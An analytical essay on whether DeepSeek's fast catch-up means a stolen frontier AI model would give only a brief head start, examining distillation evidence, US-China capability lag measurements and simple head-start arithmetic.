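# Does DeepSeek's rapid catch-up show that a stolen frontier AI model would give only a brief advantage?

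## What DeepSeek released, and the argument about theft drawn from it

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose test scores came close to those of the best models American companies were then selling. This surprised commentators, who had been putting the American lead at two or three years, and it started a long debate about export controls on chips and a less prominent one about security. The security argument is that if a Chinese company can nearly match an American frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) within months, then stealing that model would save the company only those months, and preventing theft matters less than it seemed.

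### The two models

V3 is a general-purpose language model, a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Much of the network consists of separate blocks, or "experts", and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token, so the model can be very large and still need fairly little computation per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a cut-down H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. Its main limitation is slower communication between chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked around this by having the chips communicate while they calculated, and made training more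 efficient still by doing much of the arithmetic in a compact 8-bit format.

R1, which followed on January 20, 2025, is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out a long chain of working in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI had shown a model of this sort, o1, in September 2024 without publishing how it was trained. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a method that is simple in outline. They took V3 as it stood before any training as a chat assistant and gave it problems with checkable answers. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and fixed rules scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and the format correct. The training signal for attempt *i* is its "advantage", the reward compared with the rest of its group:

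$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its written reasoning grew much longer. This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. R1 itself adds training on curated examples and a further round of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

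R1 caught up with o1 in math and competitive programming, but not in general knowledge. On the AIME math exam, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%. In competitive programming, R1's rating was 2029 and o1's was 2061. R1 trailed by 71.5% to 75.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 30.1% to 47.0% on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

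DeepSeek had also caught up only with what OpenAI was selling. Ball (2025) pointed out in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that OpenAI had by then announced o1's successor, o3, but had not released it. Such unreleased, or internal, models matter a good deal to the question of theft, because a thief inside the company's network could take one before its launch. Gregory Allen, in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives, put DeepSeek's January models about level with the best American models of the previous summer.

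### What the $5.576 million covers

The most widely repeated figure was the cost, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
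| V3, training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3, total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1, added on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

Nobody at DeepSeek hid what this leaves out. The V3 report states that the total excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which engineers retrain a model with one component changed or removed to see what the component was contributing. It is also a rental price for chips that DeepSeek had at its disposal, so it omits the cost of buying them, housing them and paying the people who used them. Allen went over the figure at more length for his think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He wrote of hundreds of experiments before the final run, and passed on an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that High-Flyer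 and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers. (He also listed fine-tuning among the omissions, which is a slip, since DeepSeek's own table includes it.)

Ball's term for the $5.5 million is marginal cost, and I think that is the right way to read it for theft too.

A company that already has the chips and staff, and has learned from its early mistakes, can train one more model for a few million dollars. A state or company starting from nothing has to pay for all of that first, so building a model rather than stealing one costs it far more than $5.576 million.

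Investors concluded instead that good models might need far fewer chips. By January 27, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17% that day. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok put the loss in market value at $589 billion and noted that the shares recovered about 9% the next day.

### Four things a rival can take

Talk of "stealing AI" runs together several things that leak in different ways and are worth different amounts.

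A model's weights are its trained parameters, which RAND, an American research organization, says "encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, or retrain it to remove its developer's safeguards. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, estimates that a model with a trillion parameters fills a few terabytes, which is large enough that a data center could be built to make removing it very hard. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 as open-weight models, so anyone may download their weights for free.

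Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models well. OpenAI's recipe for o1 was one. They are much harder to guard than weights because an engineer can remember them and take them to a new employer, or explain them in a sentence or two. Brundage suspects that protecting most of them would cost too much. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how it was developed, though he adds that a thief who reached the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too.

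Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Guo and colleagues did this openly with their own models. They took about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1, and used them to train small models from Alibaba and Meta to reason. A company can also try to distill a rival's model, since the rival sells its outputs to customers. This requires no access to the weights, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes. OpenAI has said it saw signs that DeepSeek did this to its models. Distillation produces a new model with some of the original's abilities, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the original model.

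Compute, the computing power to train and run models, in practice means chips. Unlike the other three, chips can't be copied, so a Chinese company has to buy, rent or smuggle them. Allen cites reporting by The Information on eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. Compute also limits the value of the other three, because stolen weights are useful only to someone with the chips to run them.

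Nobody has produced public evidence that DeepSeek stole a model's weights, and Allen raises outright corporate espionage by the company only as a hypothetical. The case is therefore only indirect evidence about theft. It suggests how soon a capable rival catches up without stolen weights, and from that one can try to estimate how much time stealing them would have saved.

### The argument in three premises

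Within days, The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) concluded that "no lab, closed or open source, can maintain a real, enduring technological advantage", and quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calling the protection that secrecy gives "temporary". The article does not discuss theft, but Brundage does. He raises, and rejects, the objection that weights may not be "that important anyway", given that DeepSeek had replicated o1 for a few million dollars. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Lisa Thiergart (2025) likewise asks why such protection should still matter if China is catching up, and answers that the two sides would then have more reason to sabotage each other.

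Banerjee comes closest to endorsing the argument, in a post he describes as hastily written. He says that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the frontier weights are not worth much more than what is already free. But he makes a large exception for internal models that speed up AI research.

None of them lays the reasoning out in full. Reconstructed, it needs three premises:

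1. DeepSeek caught up mainly by its own means.
2. The lag between the leader and its Chinese followers is short and will stay short, so a stolen model saves the thief only months.
3. Those months are worth little.

If all three hold, stealing a frontier model brings a brief and minor advantage. But they rest on quite different kinds of evidence. Whether DeepSeek caught up by its own means depends on what happened inside one company. This matters because a rival that relied on the outputs of American models or on leaked methods might fall further behind once American companies cut off access, and stolen weights would then save it more time. If the companies can't cut off access, the rival can keep catching up quickly, and the argument holds even if DeepSeek borrowed a fair amount.

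The claim about the lag is part measurement and part forecast. Just Security gives an average lag of roughly seven months since 2023, but that average may not hold when training runs cost a hundred times as much. DeepSeek's releases provide almost no evidence about what an advantage of a few months is worth, which depends on what the stolen model can do and what the thief wants from it.

A little arithmetic shows how the pieces fit. Count time from the month the leader finishes a model. Let *L* be the lag, the time until the follower has an equal of its own; *s* the time until the theft; and *a* the adaptation time, which the thief needs to get the stolen model running and useful. The thief's head start is then

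$$H = L - (s + a)$$

If a developer lags the leader by seven months, steals the model in the second month and takes one month to adapt it, the theft gives it a four-month head start. If it steals the model in the sixth month, it gains no head start. The argument rests entirely on the short lag (*L*) of a fast follower, meaning a developer that repeatedly matches the leader within months. But the skills that shorten *L* probably also shorten the adaptation time (*a*), so a skilled follower would lose less of its head start to adaptation than a less skilled one.

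### Edge over whom?

"Only a brief edge" can mean two things, and the argument sounds stronger than it is when they blur.

One kind of advantage is an edge over the leader. A copy of the leader's weights brings the thief level with the leader at best, and the leader goes on training the next model, usually with more chips. Ryan Greenblatt, in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, expects that if very powerful AI comes soon, China will probably steal the key American models, and the two countries will end up about equal except in compute and in how well they use what they have. A thief could still pull ahead later by putting the stolen model to better use than its owner did. None of this depends on DeepSeek's catch-up.

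The other is the thief's edge over where it would have been without the theft, which is the head start *H*. In the example, the thief is running the leader's model in the third month, while the leader is perhaps well into the next one. The thief leads nobody, but it is four months further on than it would have been, and it can use the model against a third country or in its own laboratories four months sooner. DeepSeek's speed is evidence only about this edge.

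A thief's head start depends on the models it could use without stealing one, and the thief need not be a company like DeepSeek. A small state or a criminal group could not have trained R1, but either has been able to download it since January 2025. For such a thief, *L* is the time until somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model, so its head start depends less on how quickly Chinese companies catch up than on whether they keep publishing their weights.

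## How much of DeepSeek's progress was its own

American companies and officials have disputed how much of DeepSeek's progress was its own since the week after R1 came out. The dispute is almost entirely about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, because nobody has shown that DeepSeek took weights. If DeepSeek distilled American models, its speed depended partly on American companies selling it outputs or failing to stop it from buying them.

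### What a rival's answers can teach

To distill a model, the developer of the weaker model (the "student") collects a large set of prompts, such as math problems and programming tasks. It sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher") through an API, the paid interface that lets other programs use a model, and stores the replies. It then discards the bad replies and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. Training on web text works the same way, but the replies are better text. Toner (2026), testifying to the US Senate, described distillation as one of many ways to produce training data in bulk, which every leading developer is trying to do.

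The word used to mean something narrower. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the student learned the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$, training reduces

$$-\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

An API customer usually sees only the token $y$ that the teacher produced, so training can reduce only

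$$-\log p_S(y)$$

A teacher might assign probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three ways of continuing a proof. The original method passes on all three numbers at once, while a customer sees one continuation and would have to ask many times to estimate the probabilities. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Allen adds that companies use the more advanced forms of distillation on their own models because those forms need access to a model's internals. A thief with the weights would have that access.

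CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists four ways a developer can still use the teacher's ordinary replies: to write new examples, to supply step-by-step reasoning for the student to imitate, to clean existing data, and to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The reasoning is valuable enough that many American companies hide it from customers. Grading matters most for tasks without a simple answer key, like converting a large program to another language without breaking any of its features.

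Distillation can't replace most of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Lambert notes that generating those attempts takes most of the computation. A developer also can't learn from a teacher model's replies how its owner arranged the chips. Even imitating those replies is difficult. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest ones.

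### The evidence on V3 and R1

On January 29, 2025, nine days after R1's release, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". OpenAI did not say how much. According to Lambert, OpenAI's complaint was that DeepSeek had obtained the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

When users asked DeepSeek's early models what they were, the models often answered that they were ChatGPT. For this reason, Allen, writing for CSIS, called the evidence of distillation "quite strong," and did not think it was weaker after updated versions stopped giving that answer.

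DeepSeek has an innocent explanation for the "ChatGPT" answers. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* says that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It says that some of those pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not intentionally include such answers in the final phase of that training. Lambert suspects that Chinese models that call themselves Claude were deliberately trained on Claude's replies, including its reasoning. Either route could produce a model that gives the wrong name, so the "ChatGPT" answers are good evidence that OpenAI's text was in the training data but reveal little about how it got there.

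DeepSeek's denial does not cover all of its training data. Its statement about web pages concerns the base model. Its researchers also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Neither statement covers the examples that taught V3 to behave as an assistant, some of which R1 reused for tasks other than reasoning. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek has not fully disclosed the sources of the data used to turn V3 into R1. If DeepSeek did train on ChatGPT's answers on purpose, the assistant examples are a likely place for them, and they would have improved R1's conversation more than its math.

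The case that DeepSeek's progress was its own is much stronger for R1's reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, September 2025) that R1-Zero improved through rewards for right answers, without any worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek had published the method, so other laboratories could test this. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had seen no OpenAI examples, but that replications suggested the method worked well enough without them. The timing fits too. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1, DeepSeek's researchers published the scoring rule behind R1, which compares each attempt at a problem with the others in its group.

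In the longer version of their paper, Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that V3's web data contained a good deal of written-out reasoning, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. OpenAI's models may have generated some of that reasoning, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

Allen thinks DeepSeek probably did distill, but that its innovations are also real. By March 2025, American university researchers had reproduced some of the results, and American companies were adapting the techniques. American companies had already known some of the ideas and kept them private, but others were new. Many of the improvements deal with slow connections between chips, a problem that American companies with unrestricted H100s had less reason to solve, so there was probably less for DeepSeek to copy. Allen also writes that the technical team appears to have studied and trained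 almost entirely in China, which makes it less likely that staff brought secrets from American employers.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation campaigns against their models in February 2026, as Lawfare recounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both named DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic gave figures for each company, which Lambert quotes:

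| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies on political topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

DeepSeek accounts for under 1% of the three companies' combined traffic, and Lambert expected the effect on its next large model to be negligible. CNAS makes the traffic look more significant by comparing it with the examples used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of the combined traffic would be far larger than that.

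But the three companies did not take equal shares. At Lambert's rough rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than R1's own set. That is still enough to matter if DeepSeek used all of it for fine-tuning, so "negligible" may be too strong. This estimate also covers only the exchanges that Anthropic detected.

The US government went much further on September 8, 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of six Chinese companies' development strategy, and add that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models, which they list, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3.

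The dates don't work for the original V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. Most of the listed models were not yet on the market:

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
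| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

(The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products. If they mean GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, only the former came out before R1.)

Claude 3.7 and the models listed below it could only have contributed to later versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek revised V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out too late to contribute even to the May revision of R1, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies describe, which ends in mid-2025. The agencies may have used "R1 and V3" to mean whole families of models. The list could then be accurate, but it would mostly describe what DeepSeek did after it had caught up.

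The list also omits o1, the model that R1 matched. The agencies say DeepSeek extracted skills including legal work, creative writing and question answering, but they don't mention mathematics or competitive programming, where R1 did best. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but the published evidence reveals little about how DeepSeek caught up in January 2025.

They also call the $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the data that DeepSeek got through distillation. That data would probably have added little to the dollar cost. At OpenAI's list price for o1 of $60 per million output tokens, generating a fine-tuning set as large as R1's entirely with o1 would have cost about $384,000. Distillation mainly saves a developer from repeating the research that went into the teacher model.

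China rejected the accusations without addressing the dates. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears".

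The ministry is right that distillation is common. American developers routinely distill their own models, and Lambert regards any training on data from somebody else's model as arguably distillation too. But DeepSeek gives its weights away, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Defending distillation as normal is also not a denial that Chinese companies do it, and it doesn't show how much they gain from it.

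### How much distillation explains

There is decent evidence that distillation helps Chinese developers, but nobody has measured its share of their progress. The agencies infer that it is "core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put in this much effort if it didn't help. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, urging Chinese AI companies to break free from "their reliance on shortcuts", and points out that China has few firms selling made-to-order training data, which suggests that developers get it elsewhere.

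CNAS acknowledges that it is hard to measure how much distillation contributed. A clean test would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Their developers may have distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, or may just have used their scarce chips on the skills that sell.

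Even the definition of distillation can be unclear. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to make examples for a small document-reading model, uses that small model to produce a large amount of clean text, and then trains a new model on the text. He asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT.

Lambert thinks distillation is not crucial to what the Chinese laboratories can do. It helps most at the start of fine-tuning, especially in a field that is new to the model being trained. A long stretch of filtering and reinforcement learning follows, and as this later work contributes more to the final performance, distillation contributes less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that frontier outputs give a model's reasoning an efficient start, but that Chinese laboratories would not slow down massively without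 them.

The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but Lambert thinks that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

Lambert trains models himself, so he probably knows more than officials do about which stages of training improve them, though the agencies may know more about how much data the Chinese companies took. He also works on open models and doubts that restrictions would work, so he may have reasons to play down distillation.

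### If American companies cut off access

The premise that DeepSeek caught up mostly through its own work holds up fairly well for V3 and R1. Its reasoning method and engineering were largely its own. Text from OpenAI's models probably helped, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much. The premise is weaker for later Chinese models, because Chinese companies' traffic to American models is large and its effect is unknown.

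Losing access would hardly slow a follower that is mostly independent, so a stolen model would still gain it little.

A follower that depends on a rival's replies would fall further behind if it lost access to them, and its experience with using them would probably help it get a stolen model working quickly. In the earlier example, a thief with a seven-month lag gained a head start of four months. If losing access increased the lag to twelve months, the same theft would give it a head start of nine months.

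That figure is only an illustration, and the real effect may be smaller. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for big technology companies with their own data. DeepSeek is closer to the independent group. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while companies sell access to their best models through APIs, and the strongest open-weight models can now serve as teachers too.

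However, outsiders can't distill a model that a company keeps internal. A follower that depends on distillation has to wait for the launch, so each month the leader delays the launch adds to the follower's lag, measured from the day the model was finished. A thief who takes the weights before launch avoids that wait.

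## How long China's own models take to match a stolen one

The argument's second premise is that a Chinese developer would soon have its own equal of an American model even without stealing it. Published estimates of how long this takes range from nine weeks to 14 months, partly because the lag varies between models and partly because people measure it differently.

### Why a follower can be quick

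It is cheaper to be second. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computation. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a follower that trains an equal model *m* months after the leader needs this fraction of the leader's compute:

$$6^{-m/12}$$

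After seven months, that is about 35%.

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) applies similar reasoning to DeepSeek-V3. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company should be able to match year-old American models for a quarter to a third of their original cost. V3 was weaker than those models, by a margin he put at a factor of two in training cost, so the trend predicted that it would cost about an eighth as much. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". DeepSeek's $5.6 million is an eighth of $45 million, so V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted only if Sonnet cost more than $45 million. Amodei concluded that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older and was "on trend". He competes with DeepSeek and was defending export controls on chips,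 but his arithmetic is sound if his guess about the trend is roughly right.

Falling compute requirements can't explain all of R1's speed, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, although the figure for o1 is speculative. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's first public version of o1. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, it drops by roughly half in 130 days and takes 15 months to fall tenfold. R1 wasn't really o1's equal, since it trailed in general knowledge, and that explains part of the remaining factor of five.

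Another part is that knowledge spreads as researchers change employers and gossip, and as outsiders reconstruct methods from scraps of public information. Knowing that something can be done also helps, which Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to it within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Distillation probably saved Chinese developers some compute too.

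Amodei also argues that when R1 was developed, reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and many companies could afford that. He expected this period to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. If he was right, R1's quick arrival is a poor guide to how quickly Chinese companies can match later models.

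### Measurements of the lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same score. Using models released up to December 2025, it finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 in December 2025, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed seven and a half months earlier. A single comparison like this is rough because each score is uncertain. The range for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, which equals about six months of progress, since the best American score rose by about one point a month that year.

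The US government made its own measurement in April 2026. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, math and abstract reasoning, and found it about eight months behind. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It gives each model *i* an ability $\theta_i$ and each task *j* a difficulty $\delta_j$, and finds the values that best fit the results if the chance of success is

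$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI reports abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. DeepSeek V4's closest match was GPT-5, from August 2025.

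*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from mid-2026, measures how long open-weight models took to match closed ones on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, and records the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open one doing so. The lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, which developers can't easily train on. These results cover open-weight models in general, but they barely change when only Chinese ones are included.

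*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the shortest lags, using an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It counts the days from when a proprietary model on the market first had an equal or better score to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 95 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3.

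For three recent Chinese models, there are two estimates of the same model's lag:

| Model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 months, from DeepSeek's own results | about 8 months, from CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 1 to 7 weeks, from Moonshot's own results | 95 days, from Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days, from Raschka | 6 months, on Epoch AI's index |

The estimate for Kimi K3 is based on the launch dates of the American models it seemed to match. The blogger scaling01 lists those dates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* but doubts that the apparent parity is real. The six-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from StanislavKrym, a commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on Epoch AI's index when it was released in October, and GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that score in April.

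### Why the measures disagree

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's math tests and came within a point of it on GPQA, a set of science questions. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's. However, private tests can be biased against Chinese models, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score.

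Percentage gaps are even less reliable than gaps in months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. But a percentage depends on the scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8% below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka uses, and 28% below it on the same company's main index.

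Artificial Analysis revised that main index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific work and more unpublished questions. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version but ranks twelfth on the new one. He thinks the new version is fairer, because people now want models that can finish long and difficult tasks. It probably also comes closer to measuring what a thief would want from a model.

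Estimates also differ in which gaps they count. Raschka counts only the gap at the highest score a new model reaches. But a new model usually passes several levels at once, and Chinese developers may have trailed for much longer at the lower ones. *How far behind are open models?* counts those levels too, so its lags are longer. Its method is better for thinking about theft, because a thief takes one particular model and saves the time its own country would have needed to match it.

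The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. After a Chinese model is released, its lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 this way. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. If no other Chinese company released a better model in that time, the lag would reach about eight months just before the next Kimi release.

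The better evidence points to a lag of roughly six to eight months. A two-month lag is about right only for a new Chinese model's highest score at release, on the tests that suit it best.

### Whether the lag will stay short

Chinese developers are still within a year of the leading models, even though those models have become far more expensive since 2023. Epoch AI suspects the lag has stayed steady because the ratio of American to Chinese compute hasn't changed much. It expects American data centers now under construction to widen the compute gap for the next two or three years.

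The data conflict on whether the lag has grown since R1. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since, as expected if Amodei's argument is right. Raschka's figures at release show the lag shrinking, from 130 days to 95 to 64.

According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. On November 19, a US rule also took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. With a year between releases, a lag that again started at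 64 days could reach 14 months before a new Kimi model arrived. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which is within the range Epoch AI has already recorded. These are forecasts, since the rule is only weeks old.

### The head start from a plain copy

In the simplest case, a developer with a seven-month lag steals a model on the day the leader finishes it, gets it running at once, and merely uses it. The developer is then seven months ahead of where its own work would have put it. That head start shrinks as its own researchers catch up. After four months they are three months from an equal model, and after seven they have one, so the stolen copy no longer gives the developer an advantage. With Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag, the head start would last about nine weeks, and with Epoch AI's maximum lag, it would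 last 14 months.

This assumes that the thief takes a model the public already knows about and doesn't train the copy further or use it to speed up its own research.

Every measurement above starts from the day a company released or announced a model, but as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, almost four months before releasing it on April 16, 2025. If the announced version was about as good as the released one, a thief inside OpenAI's network could have taken a model of that quality in December. DeepSeek-V3.2 appeared nearly a year after the announcement and still scored slightly below o3 on Epoch AI's index.

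The head start depends on when each side finishes its model, so the lag between public releases must be adjusted for how long each side holds its model back. If the leader waits four months before release and the follower waits one, a public lag of seven months means a true lag of ten. A thief who copies the leader's model as soon as it is finished gets the full ten-month head start.

### What the leader does next

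The lag isn't a fixed property of Chinese companies, because it also depends on how fast the leader moves. Suppose the follower is seven months behind today and the leader now improves *v* times as fast as the follower. The follower will match a model that the leader finishes *t* months from now after

$$L = 7 + (v-1)\,t \text{ months}$$

If American and Chinese developers improve at the same speed, the lag stays at seven months. Qi reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because Anthropic uses AI in its own research. If the whole American frontier sped up that much and Chinese developers did not, Chinese developers would need nearly 18 months to match a model that the leader finished a year after the speedup began. The lag measured when the leader finished that model would be only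 about nine months, because it can be measured only for models that Chinese developers have already matched.

That doesn't seem to have happened. A year after the speed-up began, Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind on Epoch AI's index. Either Chinese developers sped up too, or the American frontier as a whole has moved more slowly than Anthropic.

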